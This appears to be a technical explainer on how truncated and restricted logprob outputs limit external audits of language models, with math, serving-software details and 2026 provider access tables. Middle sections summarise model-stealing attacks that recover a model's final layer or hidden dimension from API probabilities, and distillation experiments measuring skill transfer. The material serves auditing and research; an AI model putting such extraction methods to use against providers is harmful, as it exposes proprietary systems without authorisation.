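# How truncated and restricted probability outputs distort external audits of language models

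## From a model's probabilities to what an auditor sees

A large language model produces text one small piece at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every piece in a fixed vocabulary, often a hundred thousand or more, and a separate procedure picks one. Most people who study such a model from outside the company that runs it see only the few highest probabilities, or only the text. Yet much of what they want to know depends on the probabilities, such as whether the model is overconfident or whether it would recite a passage from its training data.

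An external audit is an examination of an AI system by people who neither built it nor run it. They may be academics, regulators, contracted firms or journalists. Nearly all of them use an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send prompts to the system and receive replies. The model's probabilities pass through several steps before the auditor receives a reply, and each step can change or remove information.

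### Tokens, logits and logprobs

The pieces are tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the model computes one number for each token in its vocabulary, the token's logit. A logit can be any real number, and only the differences between logits matter. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The resulting probabilities form the next-token distribution.

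If a model's vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of those logits are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

Software usually reports the natural logarithm of a probability, called the logprob. For A, B and C the logprobs are −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408. A logprob of zero means certainty, and more negative values mean lower probabilities. The gaps between logprobs are the same as the gaps between logits (here, 1 each time), which helps an auditor work out how an endpoint has changed its numbers.

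The probability of a longer text is a product of conditional probabilities, one for each token given everything before it:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | prompt) = p(x₁ | prompt) × p(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Products like this shrink fast. Fifty tokens with a probability of 0.665 each have a joint probability of about 1.4 in a billion. Logprobs are added instead of multiplied, so the same text has a total logprob of −20.4, which is much easier to store and compare.

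### Decoding settings

A decoding procedure chooses one token from the distribution, appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back to the model. The simplest procedure is greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely token.

Greedy decoding doesn't necessarily produce the likeliest text. Suppose the first token can be X, with probability 0.6, or Y, with probability 0.4. The best continuation after X has probability 0.5, and the best after Y has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding picks X and produces a text with probability 0.30, while the best text starting with Y has probability 0.36. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows this happening with Pythia 12B, an openly available model. Given the start of a training passage, greedy decoding reproduced the next 36 tokens. At the following position, the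 passage's own token ranked second, so greedy decoding picked a different one and did not return to the passage. Sampling from the 40 likeliest tokens at each step had a 16.2% chance of reproducing all 50 tokens of the continuation.

When tokens are sampled at random, the temperature T divides every logit before the softmax. T = 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. Lower values concentrate probability on the most likely tokens and higher values spread it out, but the ranking of tokens stays the same. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. At T = 0.5, the toy logits become 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

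Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens and drops the rest. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so it keeps few tokens when the probability is concentrated and many when it is spread out. After either cut, the remaining probabilities usually sum to less than one, so renormalization divides each by their total. In the toy example at T = 1, keeping the top two tokens leaves a total of 0.910, and renormalization raises A from 0.665 to 0.731 and B from 0.245 to 0.269.

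| Settings | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no cut | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| T = 0.5, no cut | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| T = 1, top-k with k = 2 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |
| T = 0.5, top-k with k = 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0 |

Decoding usually applies temperature first, then truncates the distribution, renormalizes it and draws a token. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) gives this order as the general pipeline for the decoding methods common in commercial APIs. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, follows the same order with more steps. It first applies any bans or adjustments on particular tokens, then repetition penalties, then temperature. It then applies min-p, which removes tokens whose probability is too small relative to that of the most likely token, followed by top-k and top-p.

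vLLM applies top-k before top-p and renormalizes the probabilities in between. In the toy example at temperature 1, p = 0.7 alone keeps both A and B, because A's probability of 0.665 falls short of 0.7. Adding k = 2 raises A's renormalized probability to 0.731, which is enough by itself, so top-p also removes B and the two settings together produce greedy decoding.

Other software uses a different order. The manual page for Debian's *llama-server*, which runs models through the open-source llama.cpp library, lists a default sequence in which the cuts come first and temperature comes last. The order doesn't matter for top-k alone, because temperature never changes the ranking, but it does matter for top-p. With T = 0.5 and p = 0.8, applying temperature first raises A to 0.867, which exceeds the threshold, so A is the only possible output. Applying the cut first keeps both A and B, at 0.665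 and 0.245, and temperature then changes them to 0.881 and 0.119. With the same model and settings, B therefore appears in about 12% of draws when the cut comes first and never appears when temperature comes first.

### Two kinds of truncation

"Truncation" can mean two operations with similar notation but very different effects. A top-K list, with a capital K, reports logprobs for only the K most likely tokens at a position. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference, for instance, sets a maximum of 20 tokens per position. Shortening this list doesn't change the generated text. Top-k sampling, with a lowercase k, does change it, because the model can only sample from the k most likely tokens.

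In the toy example at T = 1, a top-K list with K = 2 contains only A and B. It omits C and its probability of 0.090 (the hidden tail mass), but C is still sampled in about one draw in eleven. Top-k sampling with k = 2 never draws C, so A and B are drawn more often.

An auditor can't conclude that a system never produces a token just because the token is missing from the list. Nor does a token's absence from thousands of outputs show that the model gives it a low probability. For example, if C's logit were 0.9 instead of 0, the model would give it a probability of 0.196, only just behind B, but top-k sampling with k = 2 would still remove it every time.

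Many top-K lists also include the sampled token when it falls outside the top K. vLLM always returns the sampled token's logprob, so a list can have K + 1 entries. vLLM's designers took this behavior from OpenAI's API. An auditor can therefore see a rare token's probability, but only when the model samples that token.

### Logprobs from before or after the settings

A server can return logprobs computed before or after it adjusts the model's output for sampling. By default, vLLM now computes them from the raw output, before temperature, penalties or any truncation. Whoever launches the server can switch to processed values, which reflect all of those steps.

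For a request at T = 0.5 with k = 2, the raw logprobs of A, B and C are −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408, and the processed ones are −0.127, −2.127 and minus infinity. Both sets are correct, but the raw logprobs describe the model's distribution and the processed ones describe the distribution the server sampled from. An auditor who mistakes one for the other will badly misjudge the probability of any text longer than a word or two, because the error compounds with each token. For a text of fifty A's, assuming the same three logits at every step, the two probabilities differ by a factor of more than a million.

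The default has also changed. According to a comment in vLLM's sampler code, the previous version of the engine returned logprobs after applying penalties and temperature. An auditor tracking a model across that upgrade at any temperature other than 1 could have seen the logprobs shift even though the model hadn't changed.

Under greedy decoding, the chosen token has a generation probability of 1 at every step because no other token can be selected. The same sampler code still reports an ordinary spread of probabilities for a greedy request, even in processed mode, because it skips the temperature step. These probabilities are useful to anyone who wants the model's distribution, but they are not the chances of generating the text.

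If a provider doesn't document the stage, an auditor who controls the temperature can often work it out. OpenAI's entry for the setting, for example, doesn't specify it. The auditor sends the same prompt at two temperatures and compares the gaps between logprobs. Raw gaps stay the same apart from numerical noise, while processed gaps scale with 1/T. For A and B, the raw gap is 1 and the processed gap at T = 0.5 is 2. Renormalization doesn't change the gaps, so this test can't detect it. But if the probabilities on a short list add up to exactly one even when many continuations are plausible, the server has probably rescaled them.

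### Five kinds of access

What an auditor can learn depends on which of these outputs the provider passes on. Five kinds of access cover most cases.

| Access | What the auditor receives | In the toy example |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | Logprobs for the whole vocabulary at each position | A 0.665, B 0.245, C 0.090 |
| Scoring access | The probability of each token in a text the auditor submits | 0.090, after submitting C |
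| Top-K list | Logprobs for the K likeliest tokens at each position | A 0.665, if K = 1 |
| Sampled text, chosen settings | Text generated with the auditor's own decoding settings | C in about 9% of draws, at T = 1 with no cut |
| Sampled text, fixed settings | Text generated with the provider's decoding settings | C in no draws, if the provider sets k = 2 |

Serving software mostly controls these outputs with separate options. vLLM has one option for the top-K list, which returns the full distribution when set to −1, and another for the logprobs of tokens in a submitted prompt. A third returns logprobs for up to 128 tokens that the user names, which helps when an auditor only needs to compare "yes" with "no". NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs* guide for its own serving software likewise separates logits for the prompt from logits for the generated text. Whoever runs the server controls all of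 these options and decides which outputs an outsider can see.

Liu and colleagues come close to ranking the five from most to least informative, at least for the probabilities. They describe an API by the number of top tokens whose probabilities it returns, from zero for text alone up to the entire vocabulary, and treat control over decoding separately. This scale works for their purpose, but it has no place for scoring access, so it can't rank all five.

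Scoring access gives an auditor the probability of a particular fifty-token paragraph in a single request, however unlikely the paragraph is. With a top-20 list, the auditor has to feed in the paragraph piece by piece, and can't calculate its exact probability if any token ranks below the top 20. The list is more useful for finding out what the model was likely to write instead, because it shows the main alternatives directly. With scoring access, the auditor has to think of each alternative and submit it.

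With unlimited requests, scoring access would be more informative, because an auditor could submit every token in the vocabulary at each position and rebuild the whole distribution. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a passage of fifty positions, that would take five million requests. In practice, therefore, each kind of access gives information that the other doesn't.

An auditor who has the full raw distribution at every position may still not know what ordinary users receive, because that also depends on settings and filters the auditor may never see. Text sampled under the provider's fixed settings is direct evidence of what users receive, so it can add information even when the auditor has the full distribution.

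### The model or the served system

An external auditor therefore has to establish first whether each measurement describes the model or the endpoint that serves it. The model is the function that maps a text to a next-token distribution. The endpoint is what the auditor queries, and it includes the model, its decoding settings and any filters or routing around it. Hayes and colleagues write the model and the sampling scheme as two separate functions because the generated text depends on both.

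An auditor who leaves the sampling settings blank still gets output shaped by default settings. By default, vLLM's server takes these from the configuration file that the model's creator published, if there is one. Modular documents a similar order of priority for its own serving system, which uses the user's values first, then the model's configuration, then the software's defaults. Debian lists llama-server's defaults as a temperature of 0.80, top-k of 40, top-p of 0.95 and min-p of 0.05, so even a request with no settings can have its probabilities truncated three times and rescaled by temperature.

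Hosted services can further alter what an auditor sees. OpenAI documents an optional moderation step that can block a reply, and warns that repeated requests with the same seed may give different results. It also directs users to a fingerprint in each response that helps them detect backend changes.

The toy model gives C a probability of 0.090, but an endpoint with k = 2 never produces it. If C is the first token of a dangerous instruction, this endpoint won't produce that instruction with these settings, but the model still can. Knowing what the endpoint won't produce may be enough for a school buying a chatbot, but it isn't enough for a regulator deciding whether the company may publish the weights, because anyone who downloads them can remove the truncation.

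## What providers expose, and why several have stopped returning probabilities

At the end of 2026, most leading commercial models give outside auditors only sampled text, generated with settings the provider has fixed. OpenAI and Google used to return short lists of top-K token probabilities for their main models but have stopped for the newest ones. Anthropic never offered probabilities and has withdrawn its sampling controls.

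### What an auditor could get in December 2026

The table covers prefilled answers and visible reasoning as well as logprobs, scoring and sampling controls. A prefilled answer is the start of a reply, which the auditor writes and the model continues. Visible reasoning is the working that a reasoning model writes before its answer, if the provider shows it. A dash means the documents discussed below don't settle the point.

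| Model and date | Logprobs | Scoring of supplied text | Sampling controls | Prefilled answers | Visible reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol (September 2026) | No | No | Fixed | No documented setting | Not in the visible output |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra (September and October 2026) | Apparently, with reasoning off | No | Apparently, with reasoning off | No documented setting | Not in the visible output |
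| Some older OpenAI models | Up to 20 per position | No | Temperature and top-p | No documented setting | Varies by model |
| Decisions API, on GPT-6 Luna (October 2026) | A probability for each yes/no question | No | — | — | — |
| Gemini 3.X (August 2026) | No | No | Temperature | — | — |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | No | No | Fixed | Rejected | Summaries |
| Open weights on the auditor's own server | Whole vocabulary | Yes | All | Yes | All |

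OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra without support for log probabilities or for custom temperature and top-p values, according to the 3 September entry in its *Changelog* (2026).

For the smaller models, the availability of logprobs depends on a setting called reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before answering. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and logprobs from any request whose effort is not "none". GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra accept "none", so they can presumably still return logprobs at that setting, but Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't accept it. Terra's default effort is medium, so an auditor who switches reasoning off to get probabilities is studying the model in a mode that many users never use.

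GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November. OpenAI's changelog entry for them describes changes to how the API preserves reasoning but doesn't mention logprobs or temperature. The earlier restrictions probably still apply, since OpenAI would likely have announced their removal there, but a single test request would show whether they do.

OpenAI's general API reference doesn't reliably show what a given model returns. OpenAI still documents its 20-token probability lists there but warns that support varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. The lists cover only the tokens a model generates, so auditors can't use them to score text they supply. A setting called Predicted Output accepts text from the user, but only to speed up a reply that matches it.

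A request can succeed without returning logprobs. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user tried several combinations of settings on GPT-5.1. A request for the top alternatives succeeded but returned no logprobs unless it also included a second setting. An auditor's software should therefore check that the response contains logprobs and not rely on the success code.

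OpenAI offers probabilities in one other form. Its *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announced the general release, on 22 October, of a service built with GPT-6 Luna for questions with a limited set of answers. According to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a developer can ask for a choice, a score or a predicate, which is an estimate of the probability that some condition is true. The article doesn't mention probabilities for choices or scores. However, the file-storage company Box, an early customer, describes routing documents with the service and sending "lower-confidence cases" to human reviewers, which suggests that choices may also come with some measure of confidence.

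In an example from Willison (2026), *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, the predicate was whether a picture of pelicans contained any mammals, and the service returned a probability of 0.0. A softmax never produces exactly zero, so the service must have rounded the number or obtained it some other way. An auditor could still use predicates, up to 400 per request, to study calibration on yes/no questions. But the results would describe the Decisions API and might not hold for Luna's answers in conversation.

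In August 2026, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether the missing logprobs in newer Gemini models were a bug or a decision, in a post titled *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. Google replied that 3.X models no longer return logprobs and that this was "WAI" (working as intended). The reply gave no reason and did not cover Gemini 4.

Some users lost access to logprobs without warning. In another thread on the same forum, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer running a classifier at temperature 0 reported that requests for five logprobs per position had worked until that day. The server now rejected them because the model didn't support logprobs. Another user reported that Gemini 2.5 had also stopped returning logprobs, but J_Kvt found that they still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash. An auditor could lose access in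 the same way partway through a study.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and says that prefilled answers return an error. The guide doesn't mention logprobs, but in April 2026 Liu and colleagues listed Claude as returning no probabilities. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives the limits for the previous model on Amazon's hosting service. A request may set temperature to 1.0 or top-p to 0.99, but not both, and the service allows no other values.

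If a provider fixes the temperature at 1 but applies no hidden truncation, an auditor can still estimate a token's raw probability from its frequency over many draws. However, the auditor can no longer use greedy decoding, which finds the top-ranked token in a single query.

The loss of prefilled answers is more serious for an auditor who has no logprobs. Suppose C has a probability of 0.090 in the toy model from the previous section, but only when the model's answer opens with a particular sentence. With prefilling, the auditor can supply that sentence, draw 1,000 continuations and expect about 90 to begin with C, give or take 9. Without prefilling, the auditor has to put the sentence in the prompt and ask the model to continue it. The model may refuse, comment on the sentence or start again, so the draws measure how it responds to the request as well as the probability of C.

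An auditor can't turn reasoning off on Fable 5.2, although the model doesn't necessarily reason before every answer. When it does, the auditor can read only summaries of the reasoning. The API returns the reasoning in thinking blocks, which work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. If a second auditor replays a saved conversation from an unlinked account, Anthropic drops the blocks and the request still succeeds, so the model continues without its earlier reasoning. The second auditor isn't notified by default, but an optional setting lists the dropped blocks. The two auditors could then report different behavior from what looks like the same conversation.

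Open weights remove all of these obstacles. DeepSeek, Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) and Alibaba (the maker of Qwen) have published weights that anyone can download. An auditor with suitable hardware can run such a model in vLLM or similar software, read the probability of every possible next token at each position, compute the probability of any text, and have the model continue from any opening. The results may not apply to the company's hosted version, which may use different settings.

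### How access narrowed

The GPT-3 API that OpenAI opened in 2020 gave outsiders more than most commercial services do today. It returned longer lists of alternatives and gave scoring access, since it could return logprobs for the prompt as well as the reply. Later chat services kept the lists for generated text but stopped scoring prompts.

In a table from April 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that GPT-4 and Gemini each returned 20 probabilities per position, OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure service returned five, and GPT-5 and Claude returned none. Users could control decoding on every service in the table except GPT-5.

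Eight months later, most of that table is out of date. Gemini's 3.X models return no logprobs, and Claude Fable 5.2 has fixed sampling settings. Anthropic began removing control over those settings before Claude Opus 4.8, according to its own account. OpenAI set a shutdown date of 23 October 2026 for the original GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so nobody can now repeat an audit that relied on their logprobs.

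Some models stopped offering logprobs but kept sampling controls. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user tested the chat version of GPT-5 and found that it accepted temperature and top-p but not logprobs. Another user's request to GPT-5 nano failed because the model accepted only the default temperature of 1. So even within the GPT-5 family, an auditor had to check each feature separately for each model.

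### The reasons providers have given

The providers' announcements barely explain why they made these changes. OpenAI's nearest thing to an explanation is an error message in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, which reads "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" but gives no reason. The reply on Google's forum confirms that the change was intentional, and Anthropic's guide only lists the settings developers should omit. Any other account of the providers' motives is inferred from the pattern of the restrictions or from risks that researchers have demonstrated.

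OpenAI's pattern points to reasoning itself. When a model reasons in private, the probability of its visible answer depends on the reasoning it happened to write. If r stands for one possible piece of reasoning and a for an answer, the chance of getting that answer from the prompt is

P(a | prompt) = Σ P(r | prompt) × P(a | prompt, r)

where the sum runs over all the reasoning the model might write. A logprob on the visible answer reports only the last factor, for the one r that the model drew.

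Suppose a model's reasoning favors answer A in 70% of runs and answer B in 30%, and the model then gives the favored answer with probability 0.99. The returned probability is about 99% in every run, but the model answers A in only 69.6% of runs. A provider might reasonably decide that such a number would mislead customers. It might also find the feature too expensive to maintain in a system built around hidden reasoning. Both explanations fit the rule that logprobs are available only with reasoning off, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed either.

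### What probabilities reveal about the final layer

Researchers have also shown that probabilities can give away part of the model. The last step in a language model turns an internal list of d numbers, h, into one logit for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. It uses a fixed table of weights, W, with V rows and d columns:

z = W h

The hidden dimension d is far smaller than the vocabulary size V. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen3-0.6B in its experiments, a small open model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and a hidden dimension of 1,024. The model's next-token distribution for every prompt therefore comes from the same 1,024 columns of weights, mixed in different amounts.

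In the toy model, the hidden dimension could be 1, with weights of 2, 1 and 0 for tokens A, B and C. A prompt for which h is 1 gives logits of 2, 1 and 0, while a prompt for which h is 3 gives 6, 3 and 0. B's logit is always halfway between those of A and C. Logprobs preserve the gaps between logits, so an outsider who saw the probabilities for enough prompts would notice this pattern and could use it to work out the hidden dimension and the relative spacing of the weights.

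*Stealing part of a production language model* (Carlini et al., 2024) used this structure to recover the final layer of commercial models through their APIs. *Logits of API-protected LLMs leak proprietary information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) showed that even limited access can reveal the hidden dimension. Neither method produces a working copy of the model. In Qwen3-0.6B, for example, the weights of the 28 layers before the final step would stay hidden. But competitors can use the hidden dimension to learn something about a model's size and design, which companies often keep secret.

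Providers have a theoretical reason to worry about exposing more than one layer. According to Nie and colleagues, Golowich and colleagues proved in 2025 that an algorithm can efficiently learn a whole model of a certain type from its probabilities if the model's logits have a simple enough structure. The proof assumes access to full distributions, which commercial APIs don't give.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini's team disclosed the attack, but they kept offering logprobs. Liu and colleagues still found top-20 lists on GPT-4 and Gemini two years later. The attack alone is therefore a weak explanation for the withdrawals of 2026. It also doesn't explain OpenAI's rule about reasoning effort well. If GPT-6 Luna uses the same weights with reasoning on and off, someone who wanted to study its final layer could switch reasoning off.

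### Distillation

Providers have a larger commercial worry that a competitor will copy a model's capabilities without access to its weights. A competitor can do this through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the text or probabilities produced by another, the teacher. A full distribution gives the student more information than a sampled token because it includes the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next token. Hiding the distribution therefore seems like an obvious defense.

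On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of using distillation to copy American models on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, September 2026). Distillation is common and legal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. Chinese officials defended it in July as standard practice, according to Reuters (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, November 2026). A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, but two people who know the Chinese developers described it as one cause among several.

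The dispute gives American companies a motive to restrict their outputs, but it doesn't show that logprobs were the problem. Anyone distilling Claude has had to work from text, because Anthropic's API returned no probabilities. Some of Anthropic's newer measures seem to address copying from text. For example, Anthropic lists "reasoning_extraction" as one reason Fable 5.2 may decline a request. The name suggests that Anthropic is trying to stop people from collecting the model's reasoning, though the guide doesn't explain it.

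### How much of a skill each output carries

Nie and colleagues measured how much a student can learn from each kind of output. They took Qwen3-0.6B, which solved 4.0% of a set of grade-school math problems, and trained it on similar problems until it solved 44.6%. This was the teacher, and its extra 40.6 points were the private skill. Each student started from the original Qwen3-0.6B and learned from one kind of output. The researchers then calculated how much of the skill it had recovered:

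share recovered = (student's score − original score) / (teacher's score − original score)

A student that reached 8.8% had therefore recovered 4.8 of the 40.6 points, or about 12%. The scores are averages over three training runs, with 500 test problems in each evaluation.

| What the student learned from | Score | Share of the skill recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, with nothing from the teacher | 7.4% | 8.4% |
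| Top-K lists on math questions | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| Full logits on math questions | 26.9% | 56.5% |
| 2,000 solutions written by the teacher | 43.0% | 96.1% |
| Written solutions and logits together | 45.7% | 102.6% |

Replacing full logits with top-K lists lowered the student's recovery by about 45 points, leaving it barely ahead of a student trained without the teacher's outputs. But providers who shorten their lists can still have their models copied, because written solutions, which any paying customer can collect, transferred nearly everything.

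Top-K lists can transfer more of a skill than the 12% figure suggests. When Nie and colleagues trained students on lists from ordinary text instead of math questions, one training method recovered 28% of the skill and two others about 7%. On a programming task, top-K lists recovered 46% and full logits 44%, so hiding the rest of the distribution gave no protection there. Students trained on the teacher's own programs fully matched the teacher. The paper also proves how much a single list leaves undetermined, but that limit applies to the distribution at one position and doesn't carry over to skills.

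The experiment's design explains much of the gap in math. The students trained on lists or logits were given the teacher's probabilities at positions in the questions, not in its solutions. If a question begins "A shop sells 12 pencils", those probabilities show which words the teacher predicted after "12", but not how it would work out the price. The researchers point out that anyone who can repeatedly query the model and append a token can generate a whole solution, so that kind of access is equivalent to generated text.

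With a commercial API, by contrast, OpenAI's lists come with the tokens the model generates, so a customer who receives the probabilities already has the solution. For a provider deciding whether to return logprobs, the useful comparison is between text alone, at 96.1%, and text with probabilities, at 102.6%. The combined method's gain of 6.5 points is small next to the 96 from text alone. The gain is about two and a half times the standard deviation between runs, so it may well be real, but it may not come from the probabilities, because the combined method also trained on extra ordinary text.

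However, this comparison is limited because text alone had already recovered almost the whole skill, leaving little for probabilities to add. Probabilities might help more when a customer can afford only a few solutions, or when the skill is harder to learn.

The setup was also unusually favorable to copying, because teacher and student had the same size, vocabulary and starting weights, and the skill came from a short period of extra training. A company that distills a much larger model from a competitor has none of these advantages, and Nie and colleagues say that transfer between different sizes and families of models remains an open question. As some evidence that text is enough for larger models, they cite the work on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, in which other models gained reasoning ability by training on its written solutions, without its logits.

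These results suggest that hiding probabilities protects a model's final layer but does little to stop others from copying its skills while the provider still sells its text. Hiding the reasoning probably does more, because the student model in this experiment learned the math skill from the written steps, although the experiment included no student trained only on final answers.

Auditors have no such substitute for probabilities. An auditor needs about three million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a reply that occurs once in a million draws, whereas scoring access would give its probability in one request. Because withholding probabilities hinders auditors much more than it hinders someone copying the model, there is a case for giving vetted auditors outputs that ordinary customers don't receive.

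## What a top-K list leaves undetermined

If a provider still returns logprobs, an auditor usually gets a top-K list at each position, with exact values for the most likely tokens and only limits on the rest. Statisticians call such data censored. For example, a thermometer that stops at 40 degrees shows 40 on every hotter day, so a reading of 40 means only that the temperature was at least 40. An auditor can still draw firm conclusions from censored data by working with the limits instead of replacing them with invented values.

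Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, as Qwen3-0.6B does, and an API lists the five most likely tokens at some position. Their probabilities are 0.50, 0.20, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.03, which add up to 0.85, so the hidden tail mass, t, is 0.15. The model spreads this mass evenly over 1,000 other tokens, at 0.00015 each, but the auditor can't see that.

### The distributions that fit the list

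The auditor can calculate t, the total probability of the unlisted tokens, exactly, because the probabilities of the whole vocabulary add up to one. No unlisted token can be more likely than the last listed one, because the list contains the K most likely tokens. Each unlisted token therefore has a probability between 0 and a cap, c, which is the smaller of t and the last listed probability. Here the cap is 0.03, which is 200 times the real value of 0.00015.

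All the distributions that satisfy these limits form the identified set. For example, one member gives 0.03 to each of five unlisted tokens, and another gives 0.03 to each of five different ones. The real distribution is also in the set, but the list does not show which member it is.

Nie and colleagues measure the width of this set in total variation, which for two distributions P and Q is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|

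This is also the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any group of tokens. The two members just described differ by 0.03 on each of ten tokens, so their total variation is ½ × 10 × 0.03 = 0.15, which equals t. No two members can be further apart, because they differ only in how they divide t among the unlisted tokens. The width reaches t whenever there are enough unlisted tokens for two such arrangements that don't overlap. Ten are enough here, and a real vocabulary has far more. But if the list omits only one token, that token's probability must be t, so the list determines the whole distribution.

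Suppose the auditor wants the probability that the next token starts with a digit. The minimum is the total probability of the listed tokens that start with a digit, and adding t, the total probability of the hidden tokens, gives the maximum. The limit can be lower for a small group of hidden tokens, because no hidden token can be more likely than the least likely listed one. If that listed token has probability 0.03, two hidden tokens can have at most 0.06 between them.

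When an API adds a sampled token from outside the top K, the auditor should subtract its probability from t, the total probability outside the top K, but keep the cap on each remaining hidden token at the Kth token's probability. For example, if the Kth token has a probability of 0.03 and the extra token has 0.00015, each of the other hidden tokens may still have a probability of up to 0.03.

The value of t is only as exact as the logprobs, which can change when a server processes the same request again. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, scored the same texts repeatedly with vLLM. The probabilities had a relative standard deviation of about 0.03% when the server grouped requests the same way each time, but 1.9% in a test where the grouping varied. Tokens near the cutoff can also move on and off the list. Over as many as 64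 repeats, the top-20 lists at one position together contained on average 3–10% more than 20 distinct tokens.

### When the API returns only relative scores

Some interfaces return logits, or logprobs shifted by an unknown constant. The auditor can still compare listed tokens with one another but no longer knows t. The hidden mass is greatest if every unlisted token ties with the last listed one, and Nie and colleagues show that the width of the identified set is then

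U = (V − K) × s / (S + (V − K) × s)

where V is the size of the vocabulary, s is the exponential of the last listed logit, and S is the sum of the exponentials of all the listed logits.

In the example, the five listed tokens together have 28.3 times the weight of the last one. Each of the 151,931 unlisted tokens could have any weight from zero up to that of the last listed token, so the hidden mass could be anything from 0 to 0.9998. The top token's probability could therefore be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.59.

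Nie and colleagues calculated both widths for their math-trained version of Qwen3-0.6B. With 20 listed tokens, the average width was 0.908 for relative scores and 0.176 for true logprobs. Extending the list to 100 tokens reduced the average for relative scores only to 0.809. Knowing the total probability of the 20 tokens therefore reduced the width far more than seeing the relative scores of 80 additional tokens.

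A renormalized list creates the same problem, although its numbers look like ordinary probabilities. The auditor should treat these numbers as relative scores unless the server really has removed every other token.

If the model is a fine-tuned version of a published one, the auditor can narrow the set by assuming that fine-tuning changed the hidden logits only a little. Assuming that none rose by more than 1 reduced the average width from 0.908 to 0.492. But when Nie and colleagues checked this assumption against the full logits, the median of the largest changes was 4.25, and even an allowance of 5 was too small at 21% of positions.

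### How far off the entropy can be

Auditors often use entropy to measure a model's uncertainty. A token with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, and entropy is the average surprise over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, the true entropy is 3.50 bits.

Two shortcuts give much lower entropy estimates. Moslonka and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, add up only the listed tokens' terms, which gives 1.59 bits here. Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, renormalize the listed probabilities first, which gives 1.64 bits. Renormalization also raises the top token's probability from 0.50 to 0.59.

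The error from renormalizing has an exact formula, which Meng, Zhao and Run (2026) derive in *AdaKP*. Think of the model as choosing a token in two steps. It first chooses between the listed and unlisted groups, and then picks a token within the chosen group. The entropies of the two steps add up:

H = H₂(t) + (1 − t) × H_head + t × H_tail

H₂(t) is the binary entropy, the uncertainty about which group the token comes from:

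H₂(t) = −t log₂ t − (1 − t) log₂(1 − t)

H_head is the entropy of the renormalized list, and H_tail is the entropy of the hidden tokens after they are rescaled in the same way. Subtracting H_head from both sides gives the error:

H − H_head = H₂(t) + t × (H_tail − H_head)

In the example, H₂(0.15) is 0.61 bits, H_tail is log₂(1,000) = 9.97 bits and H_head is 1.64 bits. The error is therefore 0.61 + 0.15 × (9.97 − 1.64) = 1.86 bits, which is the difference between 3.50 and 1.64.

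The formula seems to allow a negative error when H_tail is small, but the example Meng and colleagues use to show this can't occur with a top-K list. They imagine a nearly uniform list of 20 tokens that omits a single heavy token. If the list and the omitted token each had half the probability, the renormalized list would have an entropy of 4.32 bits and the full distribution only 3.16. However, a token with probability 0.5 would be the most likely, so it would be at the top of the list. Because of this example, they guarantee that the error isn't negative only when t is at most 1/K.

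Renormalizing a genuine top-K list never overstates entropy. Every hidden token is at least as surprising as every listed one, so including the hidden tokens can't lower the average surprise. Renormalization also reduces the surprise of each listed token by log₂(1/(1 − t)), so the true entropy exceeds H_head by at least that amount, which is 0.23 bits in the example.

The auditor can calculate tighter limits from the list. If L is the sum of the listed terms (1.59 here), then

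L + t × log₂(1/c) ≤ H ≤ L + t × log₂((V − K)/t)

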